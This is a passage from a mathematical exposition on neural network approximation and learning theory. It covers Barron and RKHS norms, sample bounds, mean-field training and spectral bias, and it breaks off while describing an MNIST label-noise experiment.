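Bach writes F₁ for the space of functions with finite variation norm, and F₂ for the space with finite RKHS norm when the units' directions are spread uniformly. Even a linear function has very different norms in the two spaces. The function v·x equals max(0, v·x) − max(0, −v·x), so its variation norm is at most 2. To write v·x as an average over uniformly spread units in d dimensions, we must give the unit with direction w the weight p(w) = 2d(v·w). The root mean square of these weights is 2√d, so the RKHS norm is 20 for d = 100.

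For a general ridge function φ(v·x), Bach uses only units whose input weights point along v or −v, with any bias. This makes the problem one-dimensional, so the total absolute weight is the same as for φ on a line, whatever d is. These units cover a vanishing share of all directions, and only a norm based on absolute weights stays finite when the weight is concentrated on so small a set. A representation with finite RKHS norm must therefore use units in every direction, most of which have nothing to do with the target.

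The two spaces require very different amounts of smoothness. Two bounded derivatives of φ are enough for a finite variation norm in any dimension. For d = 100, some functions φ with 51 bounded derivatives still give an infinite RKHS norm. F₂ requires about as many derivatives of a function that varies in all 100 directions, so the simplicity of the target does not lower the requirement.

Bach turns this into bounds on the excess error after training on n examples, assuming exact minimisation of the training error under a limit on the variation norm. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they are:

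| Target | Excess error | Factor in n that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of k ReLU units | k √d n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Sum of k ridge functions with bounded slope | k √d n^(−1/4) | 16 |
| Bounded-slope function of 2 unknown directions | √d n^(−1/5) | 32 |
| Bounded-slope function of all 100 inputs | n^(−1/103) | about 10^31 |

When Bach limits the RKHS norm instead, he obtains only the rate in the last row for every target in the table. A weak upper bound doesn't prove that kernel methods do badly, but Liu and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that, for the worst target of bounded Barron norm, the excess error of any kernel method falls no faster than n^(−1/d).

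The factor √d in the table comes from the Euclidean length of the input vector. If the hidden directions involve only a few coordinates, Bach can remove most of this factor by measuring a unit's input weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their Euclidean length. The number of inputs then enters only through a power of log d, and log d only doubles as d goes from 100 to 10,000. Irrelevant inputs therefore add little to the number of examples needed, and there can be many more inputs than examples.

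Learned features can still require a lot of computation. Drawing many random units, freezing them and penalising the sum of the absolute output weights avoids the hard search for new units. This penalty approaches the variation norm as the number of random units grows, but Bach notes that in general it takes exponentially many. At least one frozen unit has to point roughly along v, and in 100 dimensions only about one random direction in 10^16 lies within 45 degrees of it.

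### How many examples the norm calls for

The sample-size side of the theory rests on a measure of how well a class of functions can fit noise. Attach random labels ξᵢ of +1 or −1 to the n inputs, and find the function in the class that correlates best with them. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that correlation:

Rad = E [ max over f of (1/n) (ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξₙf(xₙ)) ]

Rademacher complexity is useful because of a theorem that E and colleagues give in their 2020 review. The largest difference between a function's average on the sample and its true average, over all functions in the class, is between half and twice the Rademacher complexity, up to a small term of order 1/√n.

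Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and measure the size of a unit by its absolute output weight times the sum of its absolute input weights. If the total over all units is at most Q, then

Rad ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n)

The proof has the same steps as Liu and colleagues' proof for Gaussian noise:

1. A weighted sum of units with total weight Q correlates with the noise at most Q times as well as the best single unit does. The number of units drops out here.
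2. An output weight can have either sign, which at most doubles the bound.
3. The slope of a ReLU never exceeds 1, so replacing max(0, w·x) by w·x can't make the class worse at fitting noise.
4. The best linear function whose absolute weights add up to 1 puts all its weight on one coordinate. This leaves the largest of 2d averages, one for each coordinate and sign. Each has a typical size of at most 1/√n, and the expected value of the largest is at most √(2 ln(2d)/n).

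For Q = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.065. Raising the number of inputs d from 100 to 10,000 increases it only to 0.089. For the class of all functions with slope at most 1, the corresponding quantity is of order n^(−1/d), which is 0.91 for 100 inputs.

These figures give only loose bounds on prediction error. If outputs and targets lie between −1 and 1, the squared error has a slope of up to 4, and the theorem adds a factor of two, so the bound is 8 × 0.065 = 0.52. By comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.17 on the target max(0, x₁), with x₁ uniform between −1 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 27 million examples. The theory is much more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows with d and Q than for estimating the number itself.

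A ball of radius Q in the RKHS norm also has a complexity of order Q/√n, so fixed features don't overfit more easily than learned ones. The difference is how large Q must be for the ball to contain the target. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) shows this by proving nearly the same theorem for random features and two-layer networks. In both cases, the smallest-norm model that fits the n examples exactly has an error of order (‖f*‖² + 1)/√n, where ‖f*‖ is the target's RKHS norm for random features and its Barron norm for two-layer networks. The network version also contains a factor of √ln(2d).

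The theorem for networks requires at least 8n² ln(2n²)/λ² units, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n kernel matrix and is at most 1. For n = 200 examples, that is at least 3.6 million units. The complexity bound itself holds at any width. In Liu and colleagues' version, 8R² ln(d)/ε² examples are enough to bring the complexity of networks with path norm at most R below ε. For R = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,700 examples.

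Later work improves the exponent of n, but the constants again matter more than the exponents. Liu and colleagues prove an excess error of order d² n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) for networks trained with a path-norm penalty. The exponent is 0.58 for 5 inputs and 0.505 for 100, compared with 0.5 in earlier bounds. But with 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the expression is about 95 before it is multiplied by an unstated constant. The proof uses a bound on the number of functions needed to come within ε of every network in the class. The logarithm of this number is at most 6144 d⁵ ε^(−2d/(d+2)), whereas a simpler argument gives order log(d)/ε². For 100 inputs, the first bound is smaller only when ε is below roughly 10^(−300).

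The best possible exponent is (d+3)/(2d+3), or 0.507 for 100 inputs. Li, Liu and Shi (2026) prove in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that networks with a path-norm penalty attain it up to a logarithmic factor. Liu and colleagues accepted a slightly slower rate to get a constant that provably grows only like a power of d, because a constant that grew exponentially would bring back the curse of dimensionality.

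Li and colleagues also study a range of spaces between F₂ and F₁, in which the weights of a representation are measured by their average q-th power for q between 1 and 2. Their new approximation rates for these spaces are of limited use because the spaces all lie inside F₁, for which a faster rate was already known.

All these results assume that someone has found the minimiser. Liu and colleagues compute it by rewriting the problem as a convex program, which can be solved efficiently only if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. On a single target unit with 3 inputs, the error fell at the same rate as for a kernel method using the NTK. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the path-norm solution had a much lower test error than the NTK. This fits the theory, in which the advantage grows with the dimension. However, Liu and colleagues describe their algorithm as inefficient and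 unstable.

### Mean-field gradient flow

In practice, people train networks with gradient descent. The mean-field limit describes this training in very wide networks. The network is an average of m units, and the step size is multiplied by m so that the units don't slow down as the network widens. As m goes to infinity, the units form a continuous distribution over the weights (a, w), which gradient flow moves like a fluid.

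The output is linear in the distribution of units, so the training error is a convex function of that distribution. Gradient flow can still fail to reach the minimum, because it moves units along continuous paths and can't transfer probability mass directly from one place to another. For example, if all units start with the same weights, their weights remain identical throughout training and the network is equivalent to a single unit.

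Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that a sufficiently varied start prevents this. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, restate the theorem with a short proof. It has four conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and the initial units cover every direction in the space of weights, as they do for Gaussian initialization.
- Doubling all the weights of a unit multiplies its output by four. This holds for ReLU units, since the output is a product of a and a term proportional to the size of w.
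- The output of a unit depends smoothly on its weights. This excludes ReLU, for which similar results need stronger assumptions on the data and the initialization.
- The distribution of units converges as training continues.

Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimum of the training objective.

The proof follows the weight in each direction. Let η be a direction in the space of weights, and let J(η) be the rate at which the objective would change if we added a little weight there. A unit of length r in direction η contributes weight r², and under gradient flow

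dr/dt = −2 r J(η)

so its weight changes at the relative rate −4J(η). Now suppose that the distribution has converged to something other than a global minimum. By convexity, J must then be negative in some region of directions. The cloud started with some weight in every direction, and a smooth flow never empties a region completely, so a little weight remains there. It grows exponentially, and the flow at the region's edge doesn't let it escape. This contradicts the assumption that the distribution had converged.

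For a hidden direction v, this means that units pointing near v grow until they dominate. But the argument relies on units that start near v, and a real network with 1,000 units and 100 inputs almost certainly has none within 45 degrees of v at initialization, so its units have to rotate towards v. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and the known estimates of how many units are needed to follow the infinite-width limit grow exponentially with training time. The number of steps and examples needed to find v also depends strongly on the shape of the target along v.

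Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Bach and Chizat generated data from a network of 10 ReLU units with 100 inputs, and trained networks of various widths for 10,000 steps, with 100 fresh examples at each step. Over 30 repetitions, the share of runs with a final error below 0.001 rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond 10. In a two-dimensional example with four target units, a network of 5 units could get stuck even though 4 are enough to represent the target, while networks of 100 and 1,000 units aligned all their active units with the target's. A moderate surplus of units seems to be enough for training to succeed, at least when the target is itself a small ReLU network.

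### Training both layers or only the output layer

If the network can fit the data in many ways, a global minimum of the training error doesn't determine which function it has learned. The answer is more precise for classification, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and the network predicts the sign of f(x). Its margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training examples, which is positive if it classifies all of them correctly. Scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))). The weights therefore grow without limit, so the question is which function f approaches after normalisation.

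*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that the function gradient descent converges to depends on which weights are trained. When both layers are trained, the limit is the function with the largest margin among those with variation norm at most 1. When the input weights stay at their random initial values, the bound is on the RKHS norm instead. Neither training objective contains a penalty, so the regularisation is implicit.

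A simplified model, in which each unit's direction is fixed and only its magnitude rⱼ is trained, shows where the variation norm comes from. If the network's output is proportional to rⱼ, as it is when rⱼ is an output weight, each step adds to rⱼ in proportion to how useful the unit is. Many moderately useful units then contribute to the output, and the margin grows relative to the sum of squares of the weights. If both layers contribute a factor of rⱼ, the output is proportional to rⱼ², and each step multiplies rⱼ by a factor that depends on the unit's usefulness. The most useful units soon outgrow the others, and the margin grows relative to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the finite version of the variation norm. After t steps, the best margin so far is within about log(t)/√t of the optimum when the output is proportional to rⱼ², and within 1/√t when it is proportional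 to rⱼ.

The full theorem also lets directions move, but its guarantee is weaker. It requires an infinitely wide network, an initialization that covers all directions, and smooth units such as squared ReLUs. It also assumes that the normalised distribution of units and the relative influence of the training examples both converge, which Chizat and Bach leave as open questions. For ordinary ReLU units, they prove a version that assumes a continuum of data and a further regularity condition they call "arguably too strong". There is no bound on the running time.

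The benefit for hidden structure appears in their bound on classification error. Project the data onto the r-dimensional subspace that keeps the two classes farthest apart, and let Δ be the smallest distance between opposite classes there. If no input is longer than R, the main term of the bound is

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n

apart from constants and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. For the variation-norm classifier we can choose any r, so two relevant inputs give an exponent of 2.5. For the RKHS classifier the bound holds only with r = d.

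Their experiment has this structure. The first two inputs fall into nine small discs on a 3 × 3 grid, and each disc gets a random label. All other inputs are uniform noise. Neighbouring discs are 1/8 apart, and with 15 inputs no example is longer than about 1.94, so R/Δ is about 15.5. The first factor of the bound is then about 950 for the variation norm and 5 × 10^10 for the RKHS norm. Even the smaller number is far too large to guarantee anything with a few hundred examples, but the comparison predicts that the variation-norm method should do better.

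Chizat and Bach confirmed this prediction in experiments with ReLU networks of 1,000 units. They varied the number of examples with 15 inputs, and the number of inputs with 256 examples. Averaged over 20 runs, training both layers gave a lower test error in high dimension than training only the output layer. With just the two relevant inputs, training both layers produced a class boundary made of straight pieces, as a few dominant units would, while training only the output layer produced a smoothly curved one. The test distribution was designed to suit the variation norm, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real data have such a structure.

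In another run, Chizat and Bach trained a network from very large random weights with a small step size. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the NTK, as in the kernel regime, and much later moved to the maximum-margin solution for the variation norm. If training had stopped early, the run would have shown only the kernel behavior.

### Why a wider network can learn less

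Width matters in a similar way in regression. E and colleagues trained networks on 200 examples of a target function made of a single unit. The network with 30 units behaved like the fixed-feature model only during the first phase of training, while the one with 2,000 units did so throughout.

A rough calculation explains the first phase. Suppose the network is a plain sum of m units, without the factor 1/m, and the output weights start near zero. To produce an output of about 1, each of the m output weights only has to reach about 1/m, which takes a time of order 1/m. An input weight moves at a speed proportional to its unit's output weight, so it has moved only about 1/m² by then. That is about 0.001 for 30 units and less than one millionth for 2,000.

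Training changes the input weights only while some error remains. Thirty output weights can't in general fit 200 examples, so error remains and training keeps adjusting the input weights until some of them line up with the target. With 2,000 output weights, the network can fit all 200 examples using its random directions, so the error vanishes and the input weights stop changing.

The solution a network finds this way needn't have a small norm. In the companion run, the path norm jumped near the point where width equals the number of examples. The target's variation norm was at most 1 at every width, so the jump came from the solution that training selected, not from the difficulty of the target. Mean-field scaling removes this effect because each output weight then has to reach a size of about 1, and by that time the input weights have moved by a comparable amount.

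### A separation for every input distribution

These results left open how much the advantage of learned features depends on convenient data. Many theorems since 2019 prove that gradient-trained networks can beat fixed features, for instance when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on one or a few directions. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, points out that each of these theorems assumes a specific input distribution. Barzilai proves that the advantage can persist even when the algorithm must succeed on every distribution, which answers a question Feldman and colleagues had raised earlier in 2026.

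The targets are logical formulas on d = m³ yes-or-no inputs, split into m blocks of m² inputs each. A formula outputs yes if, in at least one block, certain inputs have certain values. The learner knows the blocks but not which inputs the formula uses in each one. A linear rule on fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) features, where c is a positive constant, to classify every combination of input values correctly for every such formula.

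Barzilai's network has a group of ReLU units for each block. The training algorithm first computes the gradient for the hidden layer, adding fresh random noise to the biases for each example. It then takes a single step, moving each input weight and bias up or down by 1 according to the sign of its gradient, or leaving it unchanged if the gradient is zero. After this step, it freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent.

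The one step on the hidden layer is enough because it turns some units into counters. The noise happens to leave a few units active on only a small set of examples, all with the answer yes. In such a unit, the weights of features absent from all of those examples have zero gradient and do not change, while the other weights rise by 1. After the step, the unit therefore counts how many of these absent features a new input has. If the examples all passed the check in a given block, any value that violates the check is among the features counted, so combinations of these counters can approximate the check. Suitable units are very rare, so the network has to be extremely wide.

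The total training time for error ε is at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), while the number of fixed features is 2^(cm). The number of fixed features eventually exceeds any power of the training time, but only for enormous problems. If all the unstated constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, the bound on training time would fall below the number of fixed features at about 300 million blocks, or more than 10^25 inputs.

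The comparison also favours the network in one respect, since the lower bound for fixed features requires every input to be classified correctly, while the network may misclassify a fraction ε of them. Each group of units receives only its own block of inputs, so the wiring already contains part of the target's structure. The network learns which inputs matter within a block, and for this part the theorem holds for any input distribution.

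## Distance to a sphere: functions outside Barron space

The length |x| of an input x and its distance from the unit sphere, |1 − |x||, are both radial functions, meaning that they depend on x only through its length. Along any ray from the origin, both are piecewise linear, with slope 1 or −1. However, in two or more dimensions, |x| belongs to Barron space but the distance to the sphere does not.

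### The length of a vector

As noted earlier, |x| is proportional to the average of max(0, g·x) over a vector g of independent standard normal numbers. The constant is √(2π), because g·x has standard deviation |x| and the average of max(0, z) over a standard normal z is 1/√(2π):

|x| = √(2π) × average over g of max(0, g·x)

The total weight of this representation is √(2π) times the mean length of g, which is about √(2πd), or 25 for d = 100.

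A single draw of √(2π) max(0, g·x) has variance (π − 1)|x|². Averaging m draws gives a root-mean-square error of |x|√((π − 1)/m), so 857 units keep this error to at most 0.1 on a ball of radius 2 in any dimension. The norm grows like √d, but at any given x the typical output of a random unit with weights of length one shrinks by the same factor. No direction matters more than another, so fixed random features represent |x| as efficiently as learned ones do.

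### Where a Barron function can have kinks

A ReLU unit changes slope only on its boundary, the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0. In *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) extend this observation to infinitely wide networks. As we move through a point p in direction v, the function's slope changes by the total of a|w·v| over the units whose boundaries pass through p.

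In the formula for |x|, every unit's boundary passes through the origin, which is why |x| has a kink there. Only a vanishing share of the boundaries pass through any other given point, so |x| is smooth everywhere else.

The slope of the distance to the sphere changes from −1 to 1 at every point of the sphere. If we normalise the units, those whose boundaries pass through a given point of the sphere must have a total absolute weight of at least 2. We can choose N points on the sphere so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The totals for these points add up to at least 2N, and this sum counts each unit at most d times, so the variation norm is at least 2N/d. Since N can be as large as we like, the norm is infinite.

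E and Wojtowytsch's structure theorem describes all the kinks a Barron function can have. Any such function is a sum f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + …, where f₀ has continuous first derivatives and each later term has its kink on a single flat piece (a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, up to a hyperplane). Each of these later terms is constant in the directions parallel to its piece, so its kink can't bend, stop or change in strength.

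Because the total weight is finite, at most countably many single units can have positive weight. The proof removes these first. Among the remaining units, at most countably many circles can have positive weight, because two different circles share at most two points and single units no longer have any weight. The same argument applies to spheres of each higher dimension. The units left after the last step produce f₀.

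This makes it easy to recognise many functions outside the space:

- **The largest of three coordinates.** The kink of max(x₁, x₂, x₃) along the plane x₁ = x₂ stops where x₃ becomes the largest.
- **A product of two units.** The function max(0, x₁) · max(0, x₂) has kinks along half of each axis, and they stop at the origin. A product of two Barron functions therefore need not be a Barron function.
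- **A Barron function in bent coordinates.** E and Wojtowytsch prove that the only smooth, invertible changes of variables that keep every Barron function in the space are linear maps combined with shifts. *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* (2026) points out that this rules out a standard technique for differential equations, which is to straighten a curved boundary.

Radial symmetry itself is not an obstacle. The smooth radial function 1/√(1 + |x|²) has a Barron norm of order √d at most.

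### How slowly bounded norms approximate

We can round off the kink on the sphere and obtain a function with a finite norm. What matters in practice is how large the norm must become as the error shrinks. For some functions with slope at most 1, the answer is very bad. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that networks of norm at most κ can't in general approximate such functions with an error that falls faster than about

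κ^(−2/(d−2))

With 10 inputs, halving this error takes a norm 16 times as large. With 100 inputs, the factor is 2^49, or about 6 × 10^14.

The proof compares how well n sample points can estimate a function's average:

1. For well-chosen points, the sample average of every function with norm at most κ lies within about κ/√n of its true average.
2. For any n points in the unit cube, some function with slope at most 1 is zero near all of them but has a true average of order n^(−1/d). The distance to the nearest sample point behaves in nearly this way.
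3. If a function of norm κ approximates this one with an error much smaller than n^(−1/d), then its own sample average must be wrong by about n^(−1/d). This requires κ to be at least of order n^(1/2 − 1/d).
4. Solving for the error in terms of κ gives the exponent −2/(d − 2).

This argument gives a different hard function for each n. To get a single function that is hard at infinitely many scales, the proof sums such functions at scales that are extremely far apart.

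### How long training takes

A network trained by mean-field gradient flow, the infinite-width limit described earlier, needs time to build up a large norm. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, turn this into a lower bound on training time. Let N be the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the units. The Barron norm of the network is at most a constant times N, and N can only grow while the training objective falls:

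growth rate of √N ≤ √(rate at which the objective falls)

The objective can't fall by more than its initial value, so N grows at most in proportion to the time t. In fact N/t tends to zero, because the amount by which the objective can still fall keeps shrinking. At time t, the network therefore has a norm of order t at most, and its error on a hard target is at least about t^(−2/(d−2)). The risk, which is the true squared error, can't fall faster than about

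t^(−4/(d−2))

The exponent is 4/8 = 0.5 for 10 inputs and 4/98 = 0.041 for 100. At these rates, halving the risk takes 4 times as long with 10 inputs and 24 million times as long with 100. More units or examples don't help, because the theorem holds for any width and even when training uses the true risk.

Smoothness helps only if there is a lot of it. Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extend the theorem to targets with r continuous derivatives, for r below d/2. The exponent becomes 4r/(d − 2r), which depends only on the ratio of r to d:

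| Inputs d | Derivatives r | Exponent | Factor in time that halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.041 | 24 million |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 1.4 |

Their proof also shows that fewer than d/2 derivatives don't guarantee a finite Barron norm. For 100 inputs, 49 derivatives are too few, only slightly below the 52 in Barron's sufficient condition for a finite C. Changing the activation doesn't remove the problem. With squared ReLU units, 100 inputs and one derivative, the exponent rises only to 0.061, although here the hard target may depend on the number of units.

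Training can be this slow even when the objective is simple and convex. Wojtowytsch and E's example is gradient flow on F(x) = x^(−α) for positive x, which is convex but has no minimum because F keeps falling as x grows. F decreases only like t^(−α/(α+2)), or about t^(−0.048) for α = 0.1. Training on a target outside Barron space is similar, because no distribution of units with finite norm reproduces the target. The distribution of units therefore can't converge, although Chizat and Bach's convergence theorem assumes that it does.

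### Experiments and natural targets

Wojtowytsch and E also trained networks of 1,500 ReLU units on 20,000 points drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]^d. Their Barron target was |x − a| − |x + a|, where a is a fixed point. Their target outside Barron space was maxᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) − maxᵢ(−xᵢ − aᵢ). They scaled both targets to a root-mean-square size of about 1.

On the Barron target, the risk fell at nearly the same rate in every dimension, roughly like t^(−1.5) or faster. The network's norm changed rapidly at first, then stayed roughly constant while the units adjusted their directions. On the other target, the risk fell noticeably more slowly in higher dimensions, and the norm kept growing slowly. With only 4,000 examples in dimension 250, the training error on this target fell quickly while the test error rose. The network had 378,000 weights, enough to fit the examples without learning the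 function.

The results fit the theory, but they compare only two families of functions. The theorem proves that some hard target exists but does not show that coordinate maxima are hard in the same sense. It also concerns the limit of long training and gives no bound at any particular time. Na and Yang list finding an explicit hard target as an open problem.

The distance to the unit sphere may be quite easy to learn in practice, despite its infinite Barron norm. If the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]^100, only about two in 10^70 lie inside the sphere. Everywhere else the distance equals |x| − 1, which is a Barron function, so a network that learns |x| − 1 has practically the same risk as one that learns the distance itself.

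Moderate accuracy doesn't require an exponentially large norm, even if the data surround the sphere closely. On a ball of radius 2, the distance is a continuous function of |x|², so it can be approximated to within any fixed ε by a polynomial in |x|² whose degree k doesn't depend on d. Each power |x|^(2j) is proportional to the average of (w·x)^(2j) over all directions w, and its norm grows at most like d^j, so the polynomial's norm grows at most like d^k. The difficulty appears when ε becomes small, because k then has to grow.

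### Adding a second hidden layer

A second hidden layer removes the problem with the sphere. The first layer computes r = |x| as before, and two units in the next layer add the kink at radius 1:

|1 − r| = max(0, r − 1) + max(0, 1 − r)

This function of r has slope 1 or −1, so it doesn't magnify errors in r. On a ball of radius 2, a network with 857 units in its first hidden layer and 2 in its second can therefore approximate the distance with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in any input dimension.

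More generally, if f is a Barron function, a network with a second hidden layer can compute |f(x) − c|, which can have a kink wherever f(x) = c, so the kinks can follow curves such as the parabola y = x². Some targets need more layers. A network can find the largest of d coordinates by comparing them in pairs, then repeating this with the larger value from each pair, which takes 7 hidden layers for 100 inputs.

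Having a kink in the wrong place doesn't prove that shallow networks need many units. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a result of that kind in 2016. They constructed a nearly radial function that a network with two hidden layers approximates with a number of units polynomial in d, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to get below some constant error. E and colleagues describe the separation as a rate. For a suitable radial function, the error of m shallow units is at least of order

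m^(−1/(d−1))

although the function is a composition of two Barron functions whose norms grow only like a low power of d. With 100 inputs, halving this bound takes 2^99 times as many units. E and colleagues also deduce that any Barron function within ε of this target has a norm of at least order ε^(−(d−3)/2), with a constant that depends on d.

A radial function is hard for a shallow network to approximate if much of its Fourier transform lies at high frequencies. The transform of a single unit lies on the line through the origin in the direction of its weight vector w, so the transform of a network with m units lies on m lines. On a bounded domain these lines become thin tubes, which cover most directions near the origin but almost none far from it, unless m is exponentially large. The transform of a radial function spreads evenly over all directions, so the tubes miss most of its high-frequency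 part. The transform of |x| lies mostly at low frequencies, so a few hundred units are enough.

Eldan and Shamir's function oscillates rapidly, with a slope that grows with d. With Itay Safran, they later showed that if a radial function's slope is bounded, shallow networks of size polynomial in d can approximate it to any fixed accuracy ε, but no bound on their size can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

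### Norms for deep networks

The spectral Barron norm can be adapted to deep networks by requiring less smoothness. *Spectral Barron Space for Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Liao and Ming, 2025) proves that the rate m^(−sL) mentioned earlier, for L hidden layers of m units, is the best possible when sL is at most 1/2. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (Schneider, Ullrich and Vybíral, 2025) treats orders s between 0 and 1 by replacing sine waves with triangular waves, which deep networks can compute with few units. With one input, a wave of 1,024 periods takes 11 hidden layers of 2 units each, whereas a shallow network needs about 2,000 units, one for each kink.

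However, these spaces don't contain the distance to the sphere. The function's kink makes its Fourier transform decay like |ω|^(−(d+3)/2), while the volume of frequencies of a given size grows like |ω|^(d−1). So the spectral norm is infinite for every s ≥ 0 when there are three or more inputs. We need a norm based on the network's layers.

**The deep path norm** multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and sums the products. For the two-layer construction above, the total is about 4d + 2, or 402 for 100 inputs. This is larger than the earlier norm of 25, partly because the path norm sums the absolute input weights instead of taking their Euclidean length.

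E and colleagues prove an approximation theorem and its converse for this norm, and they bound the Rademacher complexity. The approximation theorem is wasteful, since for two hidden layers it requires m² units in the first layer and m in the second to guarantee an error of 4/√m times the norm. With m = 10,000, that is 10^12 weights between the layers. The Rademacher bound is also loose. For inputs between −1 and 1 and a path norm of 402, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 11 billion examples.

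**The residual-network norm** applies to networks in which each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. As the number of layers grows, the corrections approach a continuous flow. The norm grows exponentially along this flow, at a rate set by the absolute values of the weights. The corresponding function space contains every Barron function, with a norm at most twice the Barron norm plus 1.

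Its approximation theorem only applies to extremely deep networks. If a function has 100 inputs and norm 1, and the theorem's unstated constant is 1, the theorem guarantees a squared error of 1/√L only when the depth L is at least 10^96, even with the narrowest layers it allows. The sample bound uses a modified norm that gives more weight to paths that pass through more activations, and E and colleagues don't know whether the modification is necessary. Their bound on the risk of a trained residual network contains the target's Barron norm, so it guarantees nothing for the distance to the sphere, which is outside Barron space.

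**Layer-wise Barron smoothness** starts from the expected error instead of the size of the weights. Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, extends the variance formula from Maurey's sampling argument to deep networks. The smoothness B of a layer measures the smallest possible variance of its units, after weighting their errors by how strongly they affect the final loss. The best expected loss is then

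B₁²/m₁ + B₂²/m₂ + … + B_L²/m_L

up to higher-order terms, where mₗ is the width of layer l and we choose the infinite-width layers that make the sum smallest. For the distance to the sphere, the first layer contributes at most (π − 1)/m₁ times the mean of |x|², because the next layer doesn't magnify its errors. This calculation ignores the kink itself, where the second derivative in Welper's definition doesn't exist.

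The definition covers many modern architectures, including transformers. Welper also shows that at a local minimum of the expected loss, nearly all units in a layer contribute equally to this error. The stated contributions concern approximation and local minima and don't include a bound on the number of examples.

| Norm | Approximation theorem | Sample bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deep path norm | Yes, with a converse, but very wide layers | Yes, with a factor that doubles with each layer |
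| Residual-network norm | Yes, but only at enormous depth; the converse uses a related norm | Only for a modified norm |
| Layer-wise smoothness | An identity for the best expected loss, up to higher-order terms | None among the stated contributions |

E and colleagues state a theorem for every normed space of functions, shallow or deep, in which the functions of norm at most 1 have a Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n. This complexity gives a good sample bound, but it also limits approximation. For some target with slope at most 1, the error of approximating it by functions of norm at most κ again can't fall faster than about κ^(−2/(d−2)). Deeper networks can approximate the distance to the sphere efficiently, but in any space with this sample bound, approximating some other Lipschitz functions still takes a norm that grows exponentially with d.

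## Sums of sine waves: how frequency sets training time

The lower bounds on training time for functions outside Barron space concern worst-case targets that nobody has written down. A sum of sine waves has an explicit formula, and we can measure how much of each wave the network has learned at any point in training by taking the Fourier transform of its output.

### Ten waves at once

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a function of one input z between 0 and 1:

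A₁ sin(2π·5z + φ₁) + A₂ sin(2π·10z + φ₂) + … + A₁₀ sin(2π·50z + φ₁₀)

The slowest wave completes 5 periods over the interval and the fastest completes 50. The phases φ are random, and the training data are 200 evenly spaced points. Each of the 80,000 training steps used all 200 points, so random batches could not affect the results. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

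On average over ten runs, the network fitted the waves in order of frequency, lowest first. In a second version, the amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so the highest-frequency wave contributed 100 times as much to the target's mean square as the lowest-frequency wave. The network still fitted the low frequencies first. Rahaman and colleagues measured the output on the training points themselves, so the result is about the speed of fitting, not prediction on new inputs.

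Rahaman and colleagues also tested how sensitive each frequency is to errors in the weights. After training, they moved all the weights a short distance in a random direction and averaged the effect over 100 directions. The low frequencies in the output changed little under much larger shifts than the high ones could tolerate. They conclude that the weights which produce high frequencies must be finely tuned to one another, and so occupy only a small volume of weight space.

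Their explanation for the order of learning starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions. Its Fourier transform at frequency k is therefore at most of order 1/k², multiplied by the number of regions and the steepest slope. Steep slopes need large weights, which gradient descent builds up only gradually. In the ten-wave runs, the matrix spectral norms of the layers did rise as the network fitted higher frequencies. In another experiment, the target was a single sharp peak, which contains all frequencies equally. Capping the weights at a low value kept the network from fitting high frequencies. Adding layers helped it fit them much more than adding units to each layer did.

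Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues independently made the same observation in 2018 and called it the frequency principle. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) illustrates it with the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. A network again learns the three waves in order of increasing frequency. The paper also reviews a simple explanation for two-layer networks with tanh units. For a unit with a small input weight w, the contribution of frequency k to the gradient is roughly the remaining error at that frequency times exp(−πk/(2|w|)). With w = 1, this factor is about 500 times smaller at frequency 5 than at frequency 1.

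Classical iterative solvers for differential equations, such as the Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel methods, work in the opposite order. They remove high-frequency errors quickly and low-frequency errors last.

### Noise on handwritten digits

Images have too many inputs for a direct Fourier transform, so Rahaman and colleagues tested for spectral bias indirectly. They took two classes of MNIST digits, labelled 0 and 1, and added a wave β sin(k|x|) to the labels, where |x| is the length of the image x. They then measured the error on held-out images with clean labels.

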